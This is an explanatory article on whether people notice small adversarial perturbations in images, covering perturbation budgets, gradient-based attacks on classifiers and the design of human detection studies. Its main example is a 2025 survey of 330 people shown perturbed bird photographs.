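# Whether people notice small adversarial perturbations in images, and what their detection rates say about attack strength

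## Perturbation budgets and what it means to notice a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input image, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The models are mostly image classifiers, neural networks that take in the colour values of a picture and return a label such as "panda" or "stop sign". An attacker who knows how a network turns pixels into labels can calculate which small changes in colour will make the label wrong, and these changes can be so slight that the altered picture looks much like the original. Most research on adversarial perturbations is about how to fool models or make them harder to fool. But in many settings a person sees the same image as the model, and if they notice the tampering, they can overrule the model or discard the image. How often people notice depends on human vision, and researchers have assumed the answer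 far more often than they have measured it.

The name "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The researchers took a photograph that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a well-known classifier at the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness levels out of 255. The paper calls the changes "imperceptible" but reports no test with observers, though readers could look at the printed examples and agree.

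### How an attack searches within a limit

Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong answer in advance and made the change that produced it as small as they could. Later work more often sets a limit on the size of the change and searches within that limit for the change that most increases the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct label.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step is often enough. For every colour value in the image x, the attacker computes whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss L (the sign of the gradient). Every value then moves by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

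x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The step works because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so shifting each by one level can change the output a lot. Random noise of the same size doesn't change the sum on average, because its positive and negative effects tend to cancel.

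Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger search that takes many small steps and, after each one, moves the image back inside the limit if it has left it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard tool. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

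### The L∞ budget, one pixel at a time

Researchers usually limit the L∞ norm of a perturbation, which is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. For a perturbation δ with components δᵢ, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm allowed. Ordinary digital images store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers write budgets as levels out of 255.

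Suppose a pixel has red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 200. With a budget of 1/255, the red value can become 119 or 121 or stay at 120. Green and blue can also each change by at most 1, so the pixel has 27 possible colours.

| Budget | Range for a red value of 120 | Largest change as a share of the scale | Possible colours for the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 119 to 121 | 0.4% | 27 |
| 2/255 | 118 to 122 | 0.8% | 125 |
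| 4/255 | 116 to 124 | 1.6% | 729 |
| 8/255 | 112 to 128 | 3.1% | 4,913 |

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) treats 1/255 and 2/255 as low perturbation budgets and 4/255 and above as high ones.

The cap applies to each value separately, with no separate limit on the total change. Changing a single pixel by 8 levels, brightening the whole picture evenly by 8 levels, and adding a fine checkerboard of plus 8 and minus 8 all give the same L∞ norm. These changes are unlikely to be equally easy to see.

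### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under attack at a stated budget. Its counterpart on untouched images is clean accuracy. Without the budget a robust accuracy means nothing, as results from Redgrave and Czajka make plain. They trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel thumbnails in ten classes, and attacked it at four budgets:

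| Training of ResNet-18 | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.7% | 39.2% | 6.5% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Adversarial, at 8/255 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 62.1% | 49.6% | 28.4% |

Measured robustness also depends on the attack, because a weak attack misses harmful perturbations and makes the model look safer than it is. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counted 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be less robust than first reported. *RobustBench* (2020) addressed this problem with a public ranking of models under one common test, AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. By convention, the ranking uses budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR thumbnails and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Of the CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from the ranking,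 the most robust has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy at 8/255.

Adversarial training, the method used for the lower row of the table, means training a model on perturbed images so that it resists attack. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two opposing optimisations. The inner one searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer one adjusts the model to keep that worst-case loss low. In practice, the trainer perturbs each batch of images with PGD and trains the model to label the perturbed images correctly. The method is still in regular use. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, relies on four ImageNet models trained this way at 4/255.

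Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. In the "Clean" column, the adversarially trained network loses 17 points. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that robust models average 8.5 points less clean accuracy than ordinary models of the same architecture. A defender who picks a budget is therefore deciding which perturbations are worth losing accuracy to resist, so it matters whether that budget corresponds to anything a person can see.

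### The assumption behind the limit

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could paint over the whole picture. Goodfellow and colleagues justified a limit by image precision rather than eyesight. An 8-bit image discards all differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not respond to a change below that precision. This argument only covers a budget of about one level. Yet the same paper attacks handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, roughly 64 levels, and defends that figure by noting that people can still read the digits, which is a much looser standard than invisibility.

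Mądry and colleagues brought perception into the definition. They chose the set of allowed changes so that it "captures perceptual similarity between images", adopted the L∞ limit as a natural version of that idea, and left better versions to future research. The limit then came to stand for the claim that nobody would notice a change within the budget. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) describes the scenario this implies, in which a human inspector screens images before they reach the classifier and the attacker has to fool both.

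Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured the size of a perturbation with a pixel norm (L∞ or a relative of it). By their breakdown, none of the 27 offered evidence that the norm matches human perception. Of these papers, 20% assumed that it matches well, 50% used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. Each of the 27 had more than 100 citations, so the survey describes influential work and not necessarily the whole field.

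If a perturbation budget doesn't match what people notice, a model trained to that budget has no protection against changes outside it that people would miss, and gains little from training against changes inside it that people would catch. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later paper that repeats the survey's figures, reports both kinds of change in the thresholds of 42 observers.

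Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that moving an entire picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change in any pixel norm. They added that noticing a perturbation depends on how long observers have and whether they are motivated to look for differences. If so, a budget can be imperceptible only to certain observers under certain conditions. They also remarked, in 2018, that perturbations in recent work were usually large enough to see. Researchers kept using the same budgets anyway, and they have a good reason to, because scores in a shared ranking are comparable only when measured at the same budget.

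Authors have since become more careful with the word "imperceptible", though unevenly. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that pixel norms remain widespread while their relationship to human perception "is not straightforward". *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses a budget of 8/255, concedes that close inspection reveals the change in a minority of images, and makes "no claim of invisibility". *RAID* (2025), a set of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, avoids the word because a low score on an automatic measure of image distance does not establish what people see. By contrast, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) calls an L∞ budget of 16/255 "imperceivable", based on a majority vote of six election-security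 experts. The experts judged physical examples, which may hide perturbations better than a screen does, but six votes are weak evidence for a threshold.

### Three questions for an observer

Part of the confusion comes from treating "people are not fooled" and "people do not notice" as one finding. Experimenters can ask an observer what an image shows, ask whether anyone has altered it, or ask for some other judgement and test whether the perturbation has swayed it, without mentioning alteration. Any combination of results is possible. For example, a person may read a stop sign correctly through obvious speckling, and a perturbation may sway the answer of someone who sees nothing wrong with the image.

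In an early human study, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, showed original and perturbed handwritten digits to 349 people recruited online. They asked whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one, but not whether it had been altered. Participants identified unaltered digits correctly 95.3% of the time. They identified perturbed digits correctly 90% of the time when the distortion was below 14.29%, and 71% of the time when it was above that.

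Distortion here is the share of pixels changed, not an L∞ budget. In this part of the study, the attack drove each chosen pixel to full brightness, so a distortion of 14.29% changed up to 112 of the 784 pixels, some of them from black to white. Such specks are conspicuous. The participants evidently could still read the digits, which shows that the content survived the perturbation. The paper cites their correct labels as evidence that "humans cannot perceive the perturbation", but nobody had asked them whether the digits looked tampered with, so the study provides almost no evidence about detection.

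Whether it matters that people notice an alteration depends on what the attacker needs. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to evade an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping or a strange border, so only the content has to survive. When a guard or moderator is looking for manipulation, the attack's success depends on whether that person notices the alteration.

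In *SCOOTER*, a framework for running such studies, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) define an adversarial example, for attacks not limited by a pixel norm, using three conditions that must be measured separately. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, the model must get it wrong, and people's ratings of how modified it looks must stay within a set tolerance of their ratings for real images. They also cite work on whether perturbations influence people's judgments, including a 2018 experiment by Elsayed and others that tested whether observers with little time misclassify perturbed images.

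### Two senses of attack strength

"Attack strength" is similarly ambiguous. Redgrave and Czajka, who surveyed 330 people on whether they could tell perturbed photographs from clean ones, use the phrase for ε itself. This usage is common and causes problems only when readers need to know whether a strong attack is one that fools the model or one that people don't notice. The manual for an early software library, *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), explains that in the one-step attack, a larger ε makes a misclassification more likely but also makes the change easier for a human to detect.

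Attack strength can therefore mean how often the model fails at a given budget, or it can mean concealment, which is how rarely people notice the perturbation. Experimenters measure concealment by the detection rate, the share of perturbed images that observers say are perturbed. A lower rate means better concealment, provided the same observers do not also call clean images perturbed. An attack can be strong in one sense and weak in the other. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the standard test at 8/255 "unrealistically strong" because simple detection software caught nearly all of its images, which would make it a weak attack on any system that screens its inputs. Those detectors were programs, so their success does not show whether people would have noticed the perturbations.

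## The 2025 survey of 330 people shown perturbed bird photographs

In Redgrave and Czajka's survey, people usually noticed a perturbation of 8/255. The researchers had developed a variant of adversarial training and tested it at four perturbation budgets, and they wanted to relate those budgets to what a person can see. Their short account of the survey leaves out several details that affect how far the results can be trusted.

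### What the participants did

Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. They randomly picked five test photographs of each of the 200 bird species in the CUB-200-2011 collection, 1,000 in total, and resized them to 224 × 224 pixels. They made the perturbed versions by attacking either ResNet50 or DenseNet121, both image classifiers, and based each participant's survey on one of the two.

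The survey had three steps:

1. Participants saw a clean photograph and one perturbed at 8/255, and learned that they would have to say whether each picture in a series was perturbed.
2. They saw a second pair, this time a clean photograph and one perturbed at 1/255, as a warning that the difference could be hard to see.
3. They then went through 50 images and answered one yes-or-no question about each: is it perturbed?

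Each participant judged 50 images, which were ten photographs in five versions: clean, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Ten of the images were thus clean and forty were perturbed. If everyone answered every question, the survey produced 16,500 answers, or 3,300 for each version. Spread evenly over the pool of 1,000 photographs, that is about three answers per photograph at each budget. The total is enough to estimate a rate for the whole collection, but three answers per photograph are far too few to tell in which photographs a perturbation is hard to notice.

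### The detection rates

Redgrave and Czajka plot the share of "perturbed" answers for each version in a graph, but they print no table of the values. In words, they report this much:

| Version of the photograph | How often participants said "perturbed" |
|---|---|
| Clean | Plotted in the graph, no figure in the text |
| 1/255 | "Almost always missed" |
| 2/255 | Poor detection, no figure in the text |
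| 4/255 | A majority of the time |
| 8/255 | Over 80% of the time |

The paper's introduction states the result slightly differently, with people detecting attacks "at ε = 4.8" at a "semi-consistent rate". No participant was shown images with a budget of 4.8, so this is almost certainly a misprint for "4, 8". Redgrave and Czajka do not seem to have published a revision with exact values, since the preprint's public record lists only the original version, from 15 January 2025.

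The most important missing figure is the false-alarm rate, the share of clean photographs that participants called perturbed. A detection rate of 80% at 8/255 means that participants could see the perturbation if their false-alarm rate was 5%, but much of that 80% could be guesswork if it was 60%. Researchers can combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′, but Redgrave and Czajka don't report one.

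The reported results indirectly limit how high the false-alarm rate could have been. A photograph perturbed at 1/255 looks almost identical to the clean one, so participants should have said "perturbed" about equally often to both. If they missed nearly all the images at 1/255, they can't have raised many false alarms, and the 80% at 8/255 looks like real detection. But this depends on participants having literally "almost always" missed the 1/255 perturbations. In their results section, Redgrave and Czajka write only that people "perform poorly" on small perturbations, which would also fit detection and false-alarm rates of 40% each.

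### Four perturbed images in every five

A participant who answered "perturbed" every time would have been correct on about 80% of the images. This doesn't distort the separate rates for each budget, because the same participant would also have flagged every clean photograph. But the mix of images can change how much evidence people need before they answer "perturbed" (their response criterion). Someone who realises that most of the images are perturbed will give that answer on weaker evidence, which raises both the detection rate at every budget and the false-alarm rate.

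It isn't clear that participants realised this. Redgrave and Czajka don't mention telling them the proportion, and half of the perturbed images were at low budgets, where people mostly saw nothing wrong. Participants may well have assumed that about half of the 50 images were perturbed, which would mean about 25 "perturbed" answers. If they gave 20 of those answers to the images at 4/255 and 8/255, they would have had only about five left for the other 30 images. In that case, the mix of images would have lowered the detection rates at low budgets.

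Results from Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the other images in a series can affect how people judge an unmodified photograph. Participants rated photographs from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They were split into six groups. Half of the photographs each group saw were unmodified, and the rest were modified by a single attack, different for each group. Unmodified photographs got an average rating of 1.03 in the group that saw the most conspicuous attack but only 0.59 in the group that saw the subtlest, although both groups' unmodified photographs came from the same pool. The group that saw the subtlest attack also took longer, about 24 minutes compared with 18. Differences between the people in each group could explain some of the gap, but it is plausible, as Fazlija and colleagues propose, that without obvious fakes to go by, people examined every image more closely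 and became less sure of the real ones.

The bird survey may have had the opposite effect. Participants first saw an example at 8/255 and then ten more images at that budget. A photograph at 1/255 or 2/255 would look clean next to those. If the series had used only low budgets, participants might have detected those perturbations more often, and they probably would have raised more false alarms.

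### Seeing each bird five times

Every photograph appeared in five versions, so participants could compare them. Someone who has already seen a heron against a smooth grey sky is more likely to notice when the sky turns grainy. This probably made detection rates higher, especially at 4/255 and 8/255, than they would be for people who see each picture once, as operators of deployed systems usually do.

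How much seeing the same bird repeatedly raised detection rates depends on the order of the images, which Redgrave and Czajka don't give. Participants could compare the five versions of a bird almost directly if they came one after another, but had to remember the bird across many others if the 50 images came in random order. The order could also have made some perturbations harder to notice, since a version at 2/255 will look cleaner right after one at 8/255.

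*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) rules out this kind of comparison. The software gives each participant a separate sample of images so that no one sees the same photograph at two levels of perturbation. This rule mattered more in Borji's protocol because participants had to name the object in a heavily distorted picture, and anyone who had seen the clean version would already know the answer. Borji has so far run the protocol only as a pilot with five people.

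Redgrave and Czajka used the same ten birds at every budget, so a difference between budgets can't come from one set of photographs being easier than another. The survey is therefore better evidence that detection rises with the budget than evidence of the detection rate at any single budget.

### Instructions, attention and screens

Participants knew that some of the images were perturbed and had seen what a perturbation looks like, and their only task was to look for one. A radiologist or a content moderator has other work to do and may never have seen an adversarial perturbation, so the survey probably overstates how often such people would notice one at any perturbation budget. It may understate how often a trained inspector would notice one, because Redgrave and Czajka describe no practice beyond the two examples and no feedback on answers.

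The effect of the example at 1/255 is harder to judge. Participants learned from it that a picture could look clean and still be perturbed, which might have led them to answer "perturbed" whenever they were in doubt. It might equally have convinced them that the small perturbations were invisible and not worth looking for.

Redgrave and Czajka report no attention checks and don't say whether they excluded anybody. Fazlija and colleagues recruited on the same platform, and many of their participants failed such checks. They invited 599 people over six experiments and kept the ratings of 346. In a comprehension check, 117 people failed to find the modified picture in at least five of six pairs. Another 25 failed at least two of the six attention checks in the main task. Some of these checks were badly corrupted photographs that nobody should have rated as real, and others were pictures with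 a written instruction to choose a particular answer.

People who answer at random pull every rate towards 50%. Suppose attentive participants call 90% of images perturbed at 8/255 and 5% at 1/255. If a quarter of the sample is guessing, which is roughly the share that failed one of those two checks, the measured rates become 80% and 16%. Inattention would therefore make the rate too low at 8/255 and too high at 1/255, so the measured difference between budgets would be smaller than the real one.

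Participants' screens may also have affected detection. When a phone or a browser window shrinks a picture, neighbouring pixels blend and fine speckle partly cancels out, which lowers detection. Enlarging the picture has the opposite effect. Fazlija and colleagues admitted only people on desktop computers, but they still list differences in screen resolution among the limits of their study. The file format could matter even more at the lowest budget, 1/255. JPEG compression can change pixel values by several levels, so if the survey site compressed its images this way, it may have left little of the perturbation for participants to detect.

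Redgrave and Czajka also give no confidence intervals in the text, but with about 3,300 answers for each version, chance error is probably small compared with the effects of the study's design.

### Which perturbations the participants saw

Redgrave and Czajka name the classifiers they attacked for the survey but not the attack they used. Elsewhere in the paper they train models with PGD and test them with AutoAttack, so they could have used either for the survey. They also don't say whether the survey included images on which the attack had failed. Some attack programs return the original picture in that case, and the results would count these unchanged pictures as perturbed, lowering the detection rate.

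The choice of attack can make a large difference to what people notice. In a test reported in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks on vision-language models (models that take in both pictures and text), all with a budget of 16/255. Participants were told that exactly half of the images were perturbed, although all of them were, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. These are not detection rates, since everyone had to pick 20 images, but the attacks were clearly not equally noticeable at the same budget.

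A second test in the same paper is closer to the bird survey. Participants labelled 25 perturbed and 25 clean images as "perturbed" or "clean". At 8/255 they identified only 27.4% of the perturbed images, and they called 6.9% of the clean ones perturbed. Even at 16/255 they identified 42%. The attack was one of the two that participants rarely picked in the other test, so the result doesn't contradict Redgrave and Czajka's 80%. But it does mean that the 80% can't be due to the 8/255 budget alone.

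A third set of rates falls between the other two. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), which tests perturbations meant to protect photographs from use in personalised image generators, volunteers tried to identify the perturbed image, choosing from three answers. They were right 35% of the time at 4/255, which is about chance, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. Participants in the bird survey, by contrast, detected a majority of perturbations at 4/255. The repeated birds, the different attack and the different pictures may each account for part of the difference.

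Redgrave and Czajka also don't say whether the classifiers they attacked for the survey were adversarially trained. Their paper includes ResNet50 and DenseNet121 models with and without adversarial training, and the perturbations can look different in the two cases because an attack follows the model's gradient. An ordinary model's gradient looks much like random noise. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of robustness research, says that the gradients of adversarially trained networks align well with human perception. In practice, these gradients tend to follow the shapes in the picture. Elsewhere in the paper, Redgrave and Czajka use an adversarially trained network to mark which parts of a photograph matter for its label, because such networks give maps that people can interpret more easily.

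It is hard to say which kind of perturbation people would notice more. Speckle across a plain background is easy to recognise after one example. A perturbation that follows the feathers might blend into them, or it might form larger, more noticeable patches. The difference may also be slight at these budgets, since the review describes the effect as especially visible when the perturbation is very large.

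An adversarially trained model withstands many perturbations at 1/255, the smallest size in the range. If Redgrave and Czajka attacked such a model, some of the perturbations that participants missed may also have failed to change the model's answer.

### What Redgrave and Czajka infer

Survey participants detected over 80% of the perturbations at 8/255, so Redgrave and Czajka suggest that allowing changes this large may produce examples "too easily noticed to be considered truly successful adversarial attacks".

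They also conclude that low-budget perturbations pose a greater risk than high-budget ones, especially where a model works alongside human operators who could spot an anomaly. They reason that people can recover and learn from a mistake only if they can explain it. They write that a model that fails at a budget of 8/255 is still wrong, but even an untrained operator can identify the cause in the vast majority of cases.

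## Choosing what observers see and what they are asked

Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw each suspect photograph without the original beside it. This suits their conclusion, which is about human operators, because an operator usually has no original to compare with either. Someone who checks a training set against a stored copy does have the originals, and may catch perturbations that an operator would miss. The same perturbation can therefore have several detection rates, and an experimenter has to decide which one to measure.

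### With the original, with other clean images, or alone

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured detection under three viewing conditions. They ran 20 published attacks on six image datasets, including ordinary photographs, traffic signs and house numbers. Ten were evasion attacks, which perturb an image to fool an ordinary model. The other ten were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a model or its training data so it responds to a trigger, such as a small patch or a colour filter. Evasion attacks that needed a perturbation budget used 8/255 by default.

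Each participant filled in one questionnaire with 20 images or pairs of images. There were three versions:

- **Side by side.** Participants saw a clean image next to its altered version and said whether the two looked identical. This imitates the owner of a dataset, who still has the originals and suspects that someone has tampered with a copy.
- **With reference images.** Participants saw three clean images from a dataset and then judged whether 20 other images from it were benign or suspicious. This imitates an auditor who knows what the data normally look like but doesn't have the original of the suspect image.
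- **Alone.** Participants judged 20 images with no references. This imitates an ordinary user, such as someone who has downloaded a trained model and knows little about the data behind it.

Liu and colleagues collected 1,526 responses with 30,369 judgements, split almost evenly between the three versions.

| What participants saw | Whom this imitates | Average detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
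| The original beside the suspect image | Dataset owner | 75.9% | 5.23% |
| Three other clean images from the dataset | Experienced auditor | 62.2% | 12.46% |
| The suspect image alone | Ordinary user | 67.9% | 23.70% |

The averages cover every attack, including obvious backdoor patches, so they don't measure detection at a budget of 8/255. For evasion attacks that spread noise over the whole image, participants detected 62.0% when they saw the original side by side and 49.4% when they saw reference images instead. For patches, the rates were 92.7% and 89.0%. Removing the original lowered detection more for noise than for patches.

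Showing the original image made the biggest difference for an Instagram filter that one of the backdoor attacks uses as its trigger. Participants detected the filter in 98.6% of side-by-side comparisons, but in only 33 to 39% of cases without the original. The filter changes the colours of the whole picture, which is obvious next to the original, but many ordinary photographs have filters too. Removing the original therefore changes what the task measures, from whether people can see a difference to whether they find the picture abnormal.

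The questions also differed. When participants saw two images side by side, they said whether the images were identical, while in the other versions they said whether an image was suspicious. Someone might notice slight grain in a photograph and still call it benign, so part of the drop from 75.9% to 62.2% could come from the change in question rather than the missing original.

When images were shown without references, the detection rate rose by less than 6 points, but the false-alarm rate rose by 11 and participants' sensitivity (d′) was lower. Liu and colleagues take the higher detection rate as evidence against the idea that people who don't know the dataset easily miss perturbed images, though they acknowledge that participants without references were more suspicious of all images.

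The references were more useful for some datasets than for others. MNIST-M, a collection of handwritten digits laid over patches of photographs, looks strange even when unaltered. Participants called 48.8% of its clean images suspicious without references and 30.3% with them. For ImageNet photographs, they called fewer than 5.5% of clean images suspicious in all three versions. People already know what a photograph should look like, so reference images are probably more useful in a study of unfamiliar material.

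A side-by-side task is the hardest test for an attacker to pass. If people can't tell the altered image from the original when they see both, someone who sees only the altered image won't notice the change either. A low side-by-side detection rate is therefore strong evidence that the change is hidden, but a high rate doesn't mean that an operator who sees only the altered image would notice anything.

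Even this task needs enough identical pairs for comparison. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, showed 35 people 240 pairs, a third of them identical, to test an attack that hides its changes in the busier parts of a picture. In their own statistical test, participants called pairs altered by this attack identical significantly less often than truly identical pairs. Some of the changes were therefore evidently visible, although the paper concludes that people don't perceive the results as different from the originals.

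### Yes or no, a rating, or a forced choice

A yes-or-no question is close to an operator's decision to act on an image or set it aside, but the answer depends on the observer's response criterion as well as on what they see. An "unsure" option doesn't seem to help much. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021), five breast radiologists looking for fake mammograms had this option, and none used it for more than 6% of the images in any session.

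A rating scale records how confident the observer is, or how strong the flaw looks. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) tests perturbations meant to protect portraits from face-swapping software. It had 72 people rate visible artefacts from 1 to 5. They gave a 4 or 5 in 74.1% of ratings for one method, 34.5% for another and 7.4% for untouched portraits. The scale separated the two methods, but the high ratings for some untouched portraits show that it needs clean images as a baseline, just as a yes-or-no question does.

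Experimenters can also use a forced-choice task, in which they tell observers that one of several images is altered and ask them to pick it. Being more suspicious doesn't help here, because the observer has to pick one image regardless. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022) used this task and another in which participants saw example images one after another, then said whether a final image was manipulated or genuine. Forced choice is good for finding out whether people can see a perturbation. It is less useful for predicting what an operator will do, since operators aren't told when a set of images contains an attack.

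### How long people look

Liu and colleagues set no time limit, but their participants took a median of only 91 seconds to judge 20 side-by-side pairs, or less than five seconds a pair. With reference images, the median was 66 seconds for 20 images. Göpfert and colleagues showed each pair for five seconds and then let participants take as long as they liked to answer. This gives everyone the same viewing time without rushing the decision.

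The effect of a time limit depends on what people are looking for. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports an experiment in which people tried to distinguish AI-generated pictures from real photographs, with the viewing time set at random. They were right about 72% of the time after one second and 77% after five. Accuracy on real photographs stopped improving at that point, but accuracy on generated pictures kept rising, to 82% at 20 seconds. Finding a flaw in a generated picture can mean searching the scene for something that makes no sense. Noise across a plain sky probably takes less time to spot, so extra time may help less with adversarial perturbations than it did in this experiment.

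Experimenters can also measure how much viewing time people need. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (2021) describes a method that starts by showing people real and generated images for half a second. The software shortens the display after correct answers and lengthens it after mistakes, aiming for the duration at which people answer correctly about 75% of the time. When comparing attacks, a longer duration means the perturbation is better concealed. This allows a fine-grained comparison, but it doesn't measure how many perturbed images people would catch at their normal working pace.

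In a study of operators, it makes sense to give observers as much viewing time as operators have in their work. A content moderator may look at an image for a few seconds, and an investigator could spend an hour on it.

### Warnings, examples and feedback

People in detection studies usually know to look for alterations. This is hard to avoid, because the question itself reveals the study's purpose. To learn what unsuspecting people notice, an experimenter could give them another task, such as labelling the images, and ask afterwards whether anything looked odd. Once asked, they are no longer unsuspecting, so each person can be tested this way only once and the study needs many more people.

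Examples and feedback raise detection further. *Human detection of machine manipulated media* (2019) reports an online experiment in which people saw two photographs, picked the one from which software had removed an object, and then learned the answer. Among those who judged at least ten pairs, 78% were right on the first pair and 88% on the tenth. People in a study with feedback therefore improve as they go, so the average detection rate depends partly on how many images each person sees.

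Training doesn't always help, though. In Zhou and colleagues' study, radiologists judged one set of mammograms, studied 100 examples that showed a real image, its fake counterpart and the difference between them, and then judged a new set. A generative network had made the fakes by inserting or removing signs of cancer, which changes an image's content much more than a small perturbation does.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes detected before training | Fakes detected after | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
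|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Only the radiologist with 12 years' experience clearly improved after training. The one with 13 years caught 14 percentage points more of the fakes but recognised 16 points fewer of the real images, which looks more like a change in the response criterion than a better ability to tell the two apart. The least experienced radiologist became worse at spotting fakes. Showing that training works therefore requires testing people on clean images too, before and after the training.

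### How many images are perturbed, and how often each one appears

Experimenters often perturb most of the images in a detection study because they want as many answers as possible about the perturbations. In Liu and colleagues' side-by-side questionnaires, only 10% of the pairs were identical. The total of about 1,000 identical pairs was plenty to estimate an overall false-alarm rate, but each participant saw only about two, far too few to tell whether that person tended to report differences that weren't there.

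Showing equal numbers of perturbed and clean images is a better default for measuring what people can see, because the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are then estimated from the same number of answers. In a deployed system, however, attacks may be extremely rare, and people who almost never see a perturbed image may stop looking for one. An experimenter can imitate this by showing fewer perturbed images, but will then need many more answers to measure the detection rate.

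Observers can doubt real images even when none are fake. Zhou and colleagues gave the radiologists 100 real mammograms without telling them whether any were fake. Three of the five recognised only 53 to 60% of them as real. In the next session, where half of the images were fake, all five did better on the real ones, and one went from 60% to 94%. Practice may explain the improvement, but seeing fakes could also have taught them what a fake looks like. Fazlija and colleagues' participants were likewise more confident about real photographs when the modified ones were easy to spot.

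The range of perturbation sizes also matters. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, attacked three images of stained tissue at 50 strengths from 0 to 0.5. One doctor, who didn't know the strengths, said whether noise was detectable in each image. The estimated detection thresholds were 0.19 for attacks on one model and 0.13 for attacks on another. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, these are about 48/255 and 33/255, many times the 4/255 that most participants in the bird survey noticed.

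The texture of stained tissue may hide noise well, but the design could also explain much of the gap. If Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues spaced the strengths evenly, only four of the 50 were at or below 8/255, including the clean image. A faint perturbation might not have seemed worth reporting next to so many much noisier images. With only one observer, we also can't tell how much the threshold depends on that doctor's own idea of "detectable". Experiments on budgets up to 8/255 should have most of their test images in that range and more than one observer.

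Showing participants the same picture at several perturbation budgets, as in the bird survey, does little harm in a side-by-side task, because they see the original every time anyway. But when participants are supposed to judge an image alone, they can compare it with versions they saw earlier, which makes them closer to auditors than ordinary users. Borji's rule that nobody sees the same photograph at two levels avoids this problem. A simple way to apply it is to randomly assign each participant one version of each photograph.

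### Enlargement, screens and viewing distance

Liu and colleagues enlarged their 32 × 32 pixel thumbnails to four times their original size because people could hardly have judged them otherwise. Enlarging an image four times in width and height makes each pixel look as big as it would from a quarter of the distance. They shrank the ImageNet photographs to 200 × 200 pixels, which may have weakened the noise. Their detection rates for thumbnails and photographs therefore differ partly because of how they displayed the images.

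To test what an operator would notice, experimenters should show images at the size the operator sees. To test whether a perturbation is visible at all, they should avoid shrinking the images, and can enlarge them by repeating each pixel exactly. Smoother enlargement methods add in-between colours, which changes the perturbation.

Viewing distance matters for the same reason. On a screen whose pixels are 0.25 mm apart, one degree of the visual field covers about 42 pixels from 60 cm away and about 21 from 30 cm, so a participant who halves that distance by leaning in sees the noise at twice the size.

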